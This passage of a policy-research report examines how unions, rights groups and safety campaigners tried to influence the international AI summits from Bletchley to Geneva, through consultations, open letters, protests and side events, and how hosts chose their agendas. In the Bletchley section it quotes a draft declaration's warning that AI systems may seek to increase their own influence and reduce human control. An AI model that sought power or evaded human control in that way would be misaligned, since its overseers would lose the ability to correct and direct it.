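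France's own commission also got only part of what it recommended. It had called for a World AI Organization with binding standards, in which unions, citizens and researchers would share power with governments and companies. A host country can start a foundation with a few willing partners, but it needs the agreement of many other governments to create an organisation like that.

The consultation might still have mattered less visibly. An official defending the energy observatory to a sceptical colleague could cite the experts' support, and a foundation is easier to fund when many people seem to want it. But this would have helped the host carry out its own plans, while other proposals from the people consulted were not adopted.

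Renaissance Numérique (2025) complained a few days before the summit that civil society is usually heard in a "tick-the-box manner", only after governments have made their decisions. This is a fair description of the public vote as far as Current AI is concerned, but it is less fair to the contact groups, which started earlier. The group on trust in AI brought together some 50 civil society organisations, about 30 companies and more than 20 states. According to the press kit, the summit's products would address serious risks from malicious use, but the governments' statement does not mention these risks, despite the larger number of organisations involved.

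### New Delhi

Civil society groups began preparing advice for India on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed. Jeanmaire and colleagues describe a workshop held that day as an official side event, where 61 participants suggested ways to fill gaps in AI governance. The organisers narrowed the suggestions to ten, and 44 civil society organisations then ranked them. An organisation's first choice earned ten points, its second nine, and so on, and each suggestion's final score was the average of its points.

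The groups invited to comment on the future of the summits ranked legally binding "red lines" against certain AI systems as most urgent, with 7.25 points. Independent audits of general-purpose AI, with penalties for companies that break their safety commitments, came second with 6.52. A stronger role for civil society came fifth, and protections for equality, workers and the environment came ninth. Regular AI summits came last, with 3.16.

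The sample was small, and the respondents came through the organisers' own networks. The results may well overstate support for red lines, since many of those networks already favoured them. Still, the consultation shows that groups could agree on a short list and send it to the next host a year before the meeting.

The list included technical working groups on red lines and risk thresholds, public reports on whether companies and governments had kept earlier promises, shared methods for checking safety claims, crisis protocols, and open procedures for civil society to take part. India set up seven working groups, but on subjects such as skills, science, access to AI resources, and safe and trusted AI. An organisation that joined one could help shape a project on a subject the host had picked, but could not use the group to put red lines on the summit's agenda.

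The New Delhi Declaration did not take up thresholds or a review of earlier promises. The working groups may have influenced the details of the reskilling principles and workforce playbook it mentions, and comparing drafts of those documents would show how. But even a large change to a voluntary playbook would have been a small success for organisations that wanted binding limits.

### Geneva

Switzerland asked for advice earlier than Britain or France did. ICT4Peace held its workshop in Zurich in April 2026, 14 months before the summit, and the Swiss government announced the summit's theme and priorities in August. This timetable at least allowed outsiders to reach officials before the agenda was settled. Britain had fixed its objectives before it invited comments, and France published the results of its public vote less than three months before the Paris summit.

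The theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", is too broad to be evidence that the consultations influenced the agenda. Companies can welcome "innovation" and campaigners "trust", and a host could have chosen the theme without consulting anyone. A priority that repeated an unusual proposal from the workshop or a written submission would be stronger evidence, provided Swiss officials had not mentioned the idea before April.

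The request for travel funding and help with visas, which the Global Network Initiative heard most often from organisations in poorer countries, is easier to meet. Switzerland controls its own visas and can pay for flights without another government's consent. By June 2027 it will be possible to count how many of these organisations received help and to see whether they could enter the sessions where governments discuss the declaration.

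## Open letters, fringe events and street protests at the AI summits

Unions, rights groups and safety campaigners have also put pressure on the AI summits without waiting to be consulted, by writing open letters, holding their own meetings and protesting outside the venues. Much of this happened in the last days before a summit, when officials had nearly finished the declaration, which limits what any one letter or protest could have changed.

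### The letter to the prime minister

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group works on privacy and free expression online. The TUC's press release describes the signatories as more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners" in one line and as more than 100 civil society organisations in another, so the number of organisations is uncertain.

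Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the letter. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reports that several British unions and the large international federations also signed. The federations included the AFL-CIO, which had pushed for labour standards at the WTO in Seattle, and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers, though most of those workers probably didn't know about the letter.

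The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks. They wanted governments to deal with harms people already suffered, such as being fired by an algorithm or living under biometric surveillance. Their main demand was that the communities most exposed to these harms have an "equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

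Two days later governments published the Bletchley Declaration, which included a paragraph on human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. Fortune (2023) called these "broad strokes" but said they acknowledged many people's concerns about AI's immediate impact. The timing makes it unlikely that the letter led to the paragraph.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 September | The Ada Lovelace Institute publishes advice on the summit and lists bias among AI's risks |
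| 25 September | The government publishes its paper on the summit's scope |
| 16 October | Date on a draft of the declaration |
| 25 October | Officials' target for finishing the wording |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute; the White House announces a speech in London by Kamala Harris, the US vice president |
| 30 October | Unions and rights groups publish their letter |
| 1 November | Governments publish the declaration; Harris gives the speech |

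Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that the target of 25 October came from a document Bloomberg saw along with the draft. Officials may have missed their target, and the Bloomberg report does not mention the paragraph on rights and bias, so the letter could still have had some effect. But it would have had to change a nearly finished text within 48 hours, in a way that satisfied 28 countries and the EU, and the signatories had not proposed any wording.

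The declaration's paragraph on rights and bias also matches what the UK government had been saying since September. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government named misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation as real risks, but said existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with them. The declaration likewise lists the harms and welcomes work on them in "existing fora". It omits only mass automation, which probably mattered most to the TUC.

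Earlier criticism could explain the September paper's paragraph on wider societal risks. *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, had raised the issue of bias less than three weeks before the paper came out. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also held a round table with civil society groups, according to the UK government. Officials wrote that they did not mean "to minimise the wider societal risks", which seems to answer a complaint they had already heard. But researchers and rights groups had been making that complaint for years, and the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on the same harms. The European Commission also wanted the summit's approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation. Any of these could have prompted the paragraph, so it cannot be credited to any one group.

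The other measures that campaigners might credit to the letter also predate it. Sunak promised on 26 October that the new AI Safety Institute would study social harms such as bias and misinformation, Computer Weekly reported that week. The documents that Bloomberg saw also contained a British proposal for a yearly "state of the science" report. The official consultation was still running at that point, so it probably did not produce that idea either.

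The letter's demand for seats had little visible success. The guest list for Seoul, six months later, again included no union. The most encouraging sign was that the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, and others told Computer Weekly they wanted more union involvement in future summits. France later brought unions into its preparations for Paris.

### Harris's speech

On 1 November, while the summit was meeting at Bletchley, Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, but argued that other harms also feel existential to the people who suffer them. Her examples were a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition (Harris, 2023, *Remarks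 by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She wanted governments to address the "full spectrum of AI risk".

This was very close to what the unions and rights groups had demanded two days earlier, and it came from the most powerful government at the summit. But that government's position had not changed, so the speech does not meet the indicator on Betsill and Corell's list that requires a change in a key actor's position. Harris presented the speech as continuing work that began before generative AI became famous, when the administration brought together computer scientists, civil rights activists, business leaders and lawyers and then wrote its AI Bill of Rights. Her press secretary had announced a "major policy speech" four days before the letter appeared (Allen, 2023, *Statement by Press Secretary to the Vice President Kirsten Allen*).

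The American civil rights groups probably had some influence on this policy over several years in Washington. The speech is better evidence of that gradual influence than of any effect campaigners had in London that week. According to a White House (2023) briefing for reporters, one goal of the speech was to urge other countries to address the full range of risks, so the United States was deliberately pushing for a wider agenda than the host wanted. Campaigners had an ally inside the summit, as Jubilee 2000 did in the British government, but their ally spoke out after the declaration was finished.

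Harris also announced that ten philanthropic foundations had committed $200 million to causes including workers' rights and the prevention of discrimination, which was more tangible than anything those focused on present harms got from the declaration. American policy changed again in January 2025, when a new administration rescinded several of its predecessor's AI initiatives. The next vice president, JD Vance, then warned in Paris against too much regulation.

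### Critics inside Bletchley

Some critics of the summit were among its attendees. The *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) is dated 1 November, the day before the summit ended. Seven organisations, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, signed it, as did five individual experts. Two of the experts, Alondra Nelson and Chinasa Okolo, were still criticising the summits in 2026.

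The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then pass new ones on independent testing, legal liability and sanctions. They said that companies could not be allowed to "mark their own homework". The next day's agreement on safety testing moved somewhat towards independent tests but was not backed by law. The signatories also admitted that they were a "limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected by AI.

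The civil society representatives who attended were given a hearing. Marietje Schaake, one of the 12, reported back from a round table on frontier models in society and called for evaluations with "societal metrics", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. On the second day, Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told government leaders and company executives that a handful of private firms risked entrenching their dominance over the economy. The chair's statement on safety testing lists no civil society body, so Kak either spoke in a different session or was in the room but not listed.

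### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

The AI Fringe was a series of events held separately from the summit in the same week. It was hardly a counter-summit, since it aimed to bring together industry, civil society and academia, and the team that edited its report included the AI company Faculty as well as Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The report describes an effort to widen the conversation beyond frontier AI.

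Speakers at the AI and Society Forum, a separate event held in London the day before the summit, made sharper criticisms. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation said that talk of human extinction lets developers evade responsibility for present harms. Mary Towers of the TUC wanted unions to negotiate agreements with employers on the use of AI at work. Her request was more precise than anything in the open letter, and governments could have written it into a declaration.

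Members of the public had their say through the People's Panel on AI, for which the Sortition Foundation randomly selected 12 people from across England. They spent the week attending fringe events, questioning experts and following news from Bletchley. Their first recommendation, recorded in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023), was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. The panel presented its verdict on 3 November, the day after the leaders went home, so its members could judge the outcome but not influence it. Twelve people cannot represent a country precisely, but random selection avoids the self-selection of the French online vote.

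### Safety campaigners at the fence

The protesters at the edge of Bletchley Park on 1 November thought the summit was too timid about frontier AI. PauseAI (2023) wanted an immediate and indefinite pause in developing the most powerful models. It praised Britain for organising the summit and spending £100 million on safety, but objected that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had called a pause premature and did not expect the event to produce "hard controls". *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) describes protesters in the rain, high metal fences, and police on bikes, horses and foot. With the site secured in this way, few delegates probably saw the placards.

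Other campaigners bought advertising. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) put up a few billboards in London asking for a pause on the most advanced models. It also publicised a poll by the campaign group ControlAI and the pollster YouGov, in which 60 per cent of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. On the second day of the summit, The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023) announced an online campaign against Sunak's closeness to technology companies. The group bought adverts, made with AI, to appear on websites visited by people in and around the venue.

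Nobody at Bletchley promised a pause, and the declaration moved away from the safety campaigners' position in its final weeks. The draft of 16 October included a warning that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final version referred instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The "most dangerous capabilities" became the "most significant capabilities", and AI that "must be" safe became AI that "should be". Any of the governments could have asked for these changes, which are ordinary when 28 countries have to agree on a text. But they show that the wording was still open after 16 October and that whoever was changing it wanted less alarming language. A campaign group with a friendly delegation might have been able to defend the original sentence.

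### Seoul, May 2024

PauseAI protested in 13 countries on 13 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported about 20 people at the London protest, and KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported about a dozen outside OpenAI's offices. The protesters wanted governments to freeze work on new frontier models until companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, called for an international treaty.

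The following week, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. The promise resembled what PauseAI wanted, but it let the companies set their own thresholds. PauseAI wanted to take the decision away from the companies, and its spokesperson hoped the Seoul summit would establish that they had no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority. The companies' lawyers are unlikely to have approved the text in the seven days after the protests, so the demand and the promise probably both came from the safety research community.

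Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended on 20 May that the AI safety institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator. The leaders in Seoul announced plans for a network of institutes the next day. The public recommendation came too late to be the cause, though the Future of Life Institute may have argued for this in private for months.

Six Korean groups, including Lawyers for a Democratic Society (Minbyun), the digital rights group Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, also published a statement on 20 May. The statement, *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범을 마련할 것을* (Minbyun, 2024), welcomes the idea of an international discussion on AI risks but accuses the organisers of undermining "inclusion", one of the summit's themes. The signatories said the government had not invited groups that criticised its AI policies or properly disclosed who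 was taking part. They wanted a forum open to all countries instead of "an elite club", and a Korean law with real penalties.

The six groups had little chance of changing the summit overnight, and were probably writing mainly for Korean readers. The newly elected National Assembly was about to consider AI legislation, and the science ministry had defended an earlier bill's lack of penalties by warning that penalties could stifle industry. The summit in the capital gave journalists a reason to listen to an argument the groups were already having at home. The international text was a secondary target, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* found that it mostly repeated Bletchley.

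### Paris, February 2025

Safety campaigners had more time to prepare for Paris. In November 2024 the Future of Life Institute published recommendations, led by Bello (2024), on red lines for AI development, dialogue between the United States and China, and a link between the companies' Seoul promises and the EU's rules. None of this is in the Paris statement. A member of the institute's staff helped write the Velasco memo, so a lack of access can't fully explain the omission.

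The week before the Paris summit, the newsletter Transformer published a leaked draft of the summit statement, dated 30 January. Campaigners could therefore criticise the wording before leaders adopted it, which they had not been able to do at Bletchley or Seoul. Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI complained that governments had nothing to say about superintelligent AI. Despite public criticism from some of the best-known scientists in the field, the final statement added nothing about frontier risks. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called it identical to the leaked draft. That is at least nearly right, since the version that the EU's member states approved on 6 February differs from the final one in only one sentence of substance.

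PauseAI's protests did no better. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* announced demonstrations from 7 to 11 February to "shift main focus onto AI Safety", and PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit* mentions 17 protests besides its own. Two of the London campaigners had started the British protests nearly two years earlier, with a banner and some academic papers outside Google DeepMind. The campaigners wanted an "AI Pause Treaty" and British leadership on safety, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, but the prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not go to Paris.

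Britain refused to sign the statement, as the Future of Life Institute had called on countries to do. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said afterwards that the statement's weakness "led countries not to sign", Pascale Davies reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'* for Euronews. His explanation fits Britain better than the United States. The British government complained, much as safety campaigners did, that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security. The American vice president, by contrast, objected to too much regulation.

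Even the British case is weak evidence of influence. A government can agree with a campaign group without having listened to it, and may also prefer not to sign a text that the United States has rejected. Showing that the institute's appeal influenced the decision would require confirmation from a British official or a paper written beforehand. It would also help to know how long before the decision the institute made its appeal, because Tegmark's statement came when the refusals were already public.

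Rights and environmental campaigners were also unhappy in Paris, for their own reasons. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, sent its two executive directors, Müller and Spielkamp. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they welcomed the Current AI foundation but would not join the French government's Coalition for Sustainable AI, whose founding document contained no enforceable obligations. They called such initiatives "window-dressing". AlgorithmWatch instead joined a rival coalition of more than 100 civil society organisations on sustainable AI.

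Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, criticised the summit while attending as delegates. They wanted workers and their representatives to have a decisive say over whether employers use AI at all, and complained that most of the official solutions were about retraining. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique told Euronews that, on fundamental rights, the signatories had "just committed to talking more". She was more positive about the observatory on AI's energy use. The environment was the only subject on which these campaigners saw something they wanted, and France had chosen it as a theme well before February.

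### New Delhi, February 2026

By 2026 some critics were tired of the summits. Amnesty International, which had signed the 2023 letter asking for an equal seat at the table, published *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* as the New Delhi summit closed, as a message to governments about their next steps. In it, Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director, called the whole series "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at protecting rights. She said that civil society engagement on rights had been "woefully absent from the start" in New Delhi, and accused world leaders of praising India's technology while ignoring the country's use of facial recognition and automated welfare decisions. Amnesty had documented how an automated system in Telangana state cut thousands of people off from benefits.

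Some groups, such as the Global Network Initiative, held their own events in the city. The AI Now Institute instead published a series of essays, *Reframing Impact*, timed for the summit. In the opening essay, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, published a month in advance, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote that India's theme of "democratising" AI could lead to a challenge to the few companies that control computing power, or could just as easily bring those companies more customers. The summit's declaration, which made voluntary promises about access, came closer to the second outcome.

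### Competing demands

The two camps have often asked the same governments for opposite things. In October 2023, unions and rights groups told Sunak that he was paying too much attention to existential risk, while PauseAI told him he was paying far too little. His response could disappoint both camps. He made extinction risk the focus of his summit, although he told people not to lose sleep over it, and he declined to rush into regulation.

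In a short text, giving one camp more space leaves less for the other. Birhane described existential risk as a "non-existent" issue that companies use for cover, while a PauseAI protester at Bletchley told Rowley that he feared his eight-year-old sister would not live to be an adult. People with those beliefs will not easily agree on the agenda for a two-day meeting.

The civil society critics and the protesters agree on more than their slogans suggest. The critics at Bletchley wanted laws requiring independent tests of AI systems, and PauseAI wanted independent tests before companies built anything more powerful. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, signed the communique alongside the Algorithmic Justice League. Tara Steele, a freelance writer at the 2024 London protest, had lost work since ChatGPT appeared and also feared what later models might do. But the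 two camps called for testing in separate documents. A joint demand for compulsory testing by someone other than the developer would have been precise enough to accept or refuse, as the successful demands at the WTO and the G8 were.

The camps have begun to march together. In London in 2026, PauseAI and another campaign, Pull the Plug, drew about 300 people at the peak of a joint event, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. The event was much larger than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, but tiny compared with the 1998 protest in Birmingham. Protests this small cannot frighten a government, so if they work at all, it is by giving journalists something to report and officials a phrase to use.

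### Whether to go at all

Before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh and colleagues asked campaigners, "Should we even engage?" Small groups have few staff, and the fights they might win are usually national or local, such as those over a law on automated dismissal or planning permission for a data centre. The summits have no power to grant either. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that the summits' voluntary promises create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. A rights group that attends lends its name to this, and the host can list it as a participant. The organisers have usually reserved the second day for governments and companies, with very few critics present. Kak and Myers West concluded in Paris that a ground-up agenda for AI would grow best "outside the confines of the Summit".

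Supporters of engagement reply that the summits attract many journalists, as well as company chiefs who ignore most other international meetings. If critics stay away, the companies can describe AI unchallenged. The host's theme is also usually vague enough to argue over. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that Bletchley, the summit most concerned with future dangers, produced a "heated debate" about present ones, and that the French theme of public interest AI gave campaigners an opening to talk about competition.

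Kak of AI Now told the leaders at Bletchley about the concentration of power in a few companies, campaigners pressed the same point on France, and governments took it up for the first time in the Paris statement. That sequence, and AI Now's access to the leaders, are consistent with campaigners having influenced the text. But France had its own reason to include the phrase, because it wanted room for its companies, above all Mistral AI, in a market that American firms dominate. The case for engaging with the summits would be stronger if someone could show that the words came from a civil society paper.

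Whether the summits are worth a group's time depends largely on which risks concern it. Groups worried about frontier risks have few other places to make their case, and companies made promises at the Seoul summit that these groups can still check and publicise. Groups focused on present harms can turn to parliaments, courts, regulators and the EU's AI Act, all of which can force a company to act, and they have gained little from the summits beyond sympathetic paragraphs. A union with two people working on technology could reasonably stay away.

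Most groups have taken a middle position. The AI Now Institute criticised the Paris summit while attending it, and AlgorithmWatch went but refused to join the official coalition. This keeps them informed with only modest drawbacks, though one organisation's refusal to sign does little harm to a host. None of these groups organised a boycott, and it's hard to know whether a large one would embarrass a host or just make it easier to decide whom to invite.

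The groups have started earlier for Geneva, mostly through workshops and requests to the Swiss government. The timing of previous summits suggests that any open letter should also arrive early. Officials meant to finish the Bletchley text a week before the meeting, the EU's member states approved the Paris text four days before, and the New Delhi draft was nearly final six days before. A letter published in the week of 21 June 2027 would get press coverage but come too late to change the declaration. One that reached Swiss officials in early spring with a proposed sentence could still affect the drafting, and researchers could later check whether the declaration included that sentence.

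## Who set each agenda: accounts from hosts, experts and reporters

Most letters and protests came too late to change a declaration. But a host chooses its theme many months before its summit, and outside pressure could have influenced that choice. Hosts, advisers and reporters have described how the themes were chosen, though most of them had an interest in how the story was told.

### How frontier risks became Britain's theme

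In March 2023 the British government, not yet worried about catastrophe, published a white paper on AI that put growth first. Donelan wrote of making Britain an "AI superpower", and ministers thought it was too early to regulate the large models behind products like ChatGPT. The government also promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to give Britain "sovereign capabilities". It already wanted to be "a global standard bearer for AI safety", but saw this as another way to compete with other countries.

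Ritchie and colleagues give the fullest account of what happened next, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British think tank that studies frontier risks. Around the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran a Cambridge centre on existential risk, and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in a debate on data protection law to argue that companies should have to show their systems are safe. Some members of the House of Lords thought the government's plans were already out of date.

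In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed how severe the existential risk was, and the executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. All three executives also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, but the center released it on 30 May, almost certainly too late to have prompted the meeting.

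Sunak announced the summit in June, saying he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He also turned the taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth in charge of it. Hogarth had recently written of the race to build ever more general AI that "we are not powerless to slow down this race".

### Nonprofits, companies or the prime minister

Some critics of Bletchley think that safety nonprofits and their wealthy donors set the summit's agenda, and there is some truth in this. Researchers and nonprofits had worked on extinction risk for years before any prime minister discussed it. They also helped to supply the summit's vocabulary. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the GovAI history, led a 2023 paper on "frontier AI regulation", and the word "frontier" soon caught on. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded a Frontier Model Forum, and the government renamed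 its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth is the clearest case of someone who signed a campaign letter and then took a government job on the same subject.

The part about donors is harder to support. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given money to both the Center for AI Safety and GovAI. A grant shows that a donor wanted people to work on a subject, but it would take a memo or an adviser's testimony to show that Sunak chose the subject because of the donor.

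The nonprofits also got little of what they asked for. The letter's signatories wanted a pause, new regulators, certification and rules on liability. Sunak offered none of these, and said just before the summit that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Matt Clifford, his other main adviser on the summit, was not a campaigner either. He had called a pause premature, and the next government asked him to write a plan for getting more economic benefit from AI.

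Company leaders had access that campaigners lacked, and by this account they recommended the summit to the prime minister in person. The account is second-hand, because Ritchie and colleagues took it from a journalist's report. But it is more believable coming from an institute devoted to frontier risks, which has some reason to stress the influence of the public warnings instead.

The companies benefited from a meeting about future models because it put little pressure on the products they already sold. Rules for the most powerful systems might also burden smaller rivals, and critics of frontier regulation worried at the time that it would centralise power. But executives who wanted only to avoid trouble would probably not have told the public that their technology might kill everyone.

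Sunak had his own reasons for hosting the summit. The economy was growing slowly, and Britain was looking for a role outside the EU. It could not match American companies, the size of the EU's market or China's influence, but it could bring them all together. Hawks in his party objected to inviting China, but he did so because his team thought an agreement would mean much less without it.

Any government could have acted on the public letters, but only Britain's called a summit on AI safety that summer. The warnings came mostly from scientists and nonprofits, and the company heads brought them to Downing Street along with a proposal, but Sunak's wish for an international role probably explains why the summit happened in Britain. In October he also cited stark warnings from the intelligence services. The government had already published the summit's scope by then, so those warnings could at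 most have helped him defend it.

### Seoul and the fear of missing out

South Korea left "safety" out of its summit's name and made innovation and inclusivity priorities alongside safety. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a GovAI post from January 2025, Dennis and colleagues treat this as a partial widening, since the meeting remained small and companies made their safety commitments there. Britain co-hosted the summit, so the change is very unlikely to have been a rejection of Bletchley.

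Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested that such themes appeal to governments because many countries' biggest worry about AI is missing out on it. This is an outsider's inference about governments in general, and a Korean official's account of the decision would be better evidence.

The word "inclusivity" probably did not come from Korean campaigners. Just before the summit, six of their groups complained that the organisers had left out critics of the government.

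### France changes the subject

France had known since Bletchley that it would host a later summit, and its government already disliked the way Britain and the United States talked about AI. The government had almost caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken the rules on the most powerful models. France's AI commission, which reported in March 2024, objected to an American order that made providers of computing power tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow down foreign developers and make economic espionage easier. As Pouget points out, the United States had imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies too.

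France's alternative was "openness", meaning an AI industry in which newcomers could challenge the dominant American companies. President Macron had promoted it since 2018, and it suited Mistral AI, which releases open models. In July 2024 Pouget warned that other countries might see this vision as a way to protect French companies.

Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit, is the nearest thing to a first-hand source. Shortly before it opened, she told an interviewer that there was no evidence today for the risk of an AI system escaping human control, and described the time of Bletchley as "a bit of a science fiction moment". Bouverot had earlier led the mobile phone operators' international association and a French facial recognition company, and had co-founded a nonprofit for responsible AI. She was promoting her summit in the interview, so her words are good evidence of the message France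 wanted to send but weaker evidence of all the reasons behind it.

Investment was one of those reasons. In his speech on the first day, Macron advertised France's nuclear power to companies that need electricity for data centres. "Here we just 'plug baby, plug!'", he said, mocking President Trump's slogan about drilling for oil. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, brought a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. CSIS concluded that Macron wanted to present France as Europe's leader in AI. He also announced €109 billion for France, which is hard to explain as a response to campaigners.

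Safety researchers did not foresee how far France would move the summit's agenda away from safety. Three weeks before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues still described safety as a core component of it, within the theme of trust, and expected the progress made at Bletchley and Seoul to continue. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that organisations hurriedly arranged talks on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The summit's own session on the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

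Ó hÉigeartaigh was in Paris and admits that he and many colleagues had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. His side lost, but his account is more credible because he admits an error instead of complaining. CSIS similarly describes around 100 side events where researchers and campaigners seemed to be having a separate summit.

### Why Washington and London refused

The summit opened three weeks after Trump returned to office. Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders he had not come to talk about AI safety. He warned that hasty laws could kill the technology and criticised two European laws, one on online platforms and one on data protection. He said the United States would work with partners, but not with authoritarian governments that used AI for censorship and surveillance.

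The speech is a first-hand account of American policy, but it does not fully explain the refusal to sign, because the Paris statement imposed no regulation. Other accounts give further reasons. According to the RUSI commentary, the *Times* of London reported on the first day that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's effects on the environment, and the United Nations. CSIS had heard that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and inclusivity.

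These reports fit the texts fairly well. The final Paris statement covered energy and the UN and kept "inclusive" in its title, and the United States refused to sign it. The New Delhi statement a year later dropped "inclusive", "sustainable" and the UN's new bodies, and the United States signed. India may have written the text with Washington in mind or may have preferred it that way itself. The earliest drafts would help to show which.

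The pattern also helps answer who removed frontier risks from the Paris statement. France seems to have resisted two of the three reported US demands, so it was not simply obeying. It had no position to concede on existential risk, because the French commission had dismissed the subject ten months before Trump took office. American pressure was therefore not needed to remove it, though a Democratic administration might have asked France to put it back.

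Britain's stated reason was that the text was vague on global governance and weak on national security, which matches what ministers were saying elsewhere. RUSI's commentary quotes Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

But Britain also had reason to stay close to Washington. The Labour Party had promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies building the most powerful models, and then delayed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest it feared losing investment, particularly from America. Kyle said that dealing with companies that spend more on innovation than the British state required "a sense of statecraft". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute within days of the summit, which fits both a sincere interest in national security and a wish to please Trump's officials, who preferred to talk about security.

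The date of the decision might help show whether Britain objected to the substance of the draft or followed the United States. The draft had leaked the week before the summit, so British officials probably had time to object to its substance. If ministers decided only after hearing that the United States would refuse, the official reason looks like a polite excuse.

### Growth, popularity and DeepSeek

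In *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit*, written for the British consultancy Public First, Ross (2025) thinks that no host could have kept the focus of Bletchley. In his view, politicians everywhere wanted growth, more people had begun using AI and liked it, and governments had started to want their own AI industries. After the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek appeared, governments came to believe that building a strong model was cheaper than they had thought.

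Public First has done research for Microsoft and Google Cloud on the economic benefits of their products, so it has an interest in an account that emphasizes opportunity. The argument is still sensible, and its parts can be checked against the dates of events. France's new emphasis was public by July 2024, so nothing that happened later can have caused it.

| Possible cause of the French theme | When it appeared | Verdict |
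|---|---|---|
| French support for its own AI industry | Before the EU's AI Act passed in March 2024 | Early enough, and first-hand evidence supports it |
| Criticism of Bletchley by groups concerned with present harms | October and November 2023 | Early enough, but needs evidence that French officials acted on it |
| Wider use of AI at work and at home | During 2023 and 2024 | Early enough, though it would have affected every host |
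| DeepSeek's success | January 2025 | Too late for France, but in time to influence India |
| The new American administration | January 2025 | Too late for the theme, but in time to influence who signed |

Public First's own polling does not fully fit its account. British and American voters worried most about AI's effect on jobs and its use to manipulate information. If governments had only been following public opinion, they would have talked more about both. The Paris statement did address work, but leaders there mainly announced investment.

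### India's reasons

India had co-chaired the Paris summit and had begun to warn publicly against heavy global regulation that might keep out new companies. Its ideas for its own summit came from its foreign and economic policy. Deshmukh and colleagues, who studied official material a month before India's summit, say the government wanted to lead the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. India had cultivated that role as chair of the G20 group of large economies in 2023. Officials spoke of giving the Global South a voice and sharing AI's resources more widely.

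The government also wanted foreign technology companies to invest. It promoted India as the "use case capital" of the world, with huge numbers of potential users and a lot of data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced projects there. Deshmukh and colleagues think seeking this investment contradicts the official talk of a "third way" between the United States and China, because Indian start-ups depend on American companies for models and computing power.

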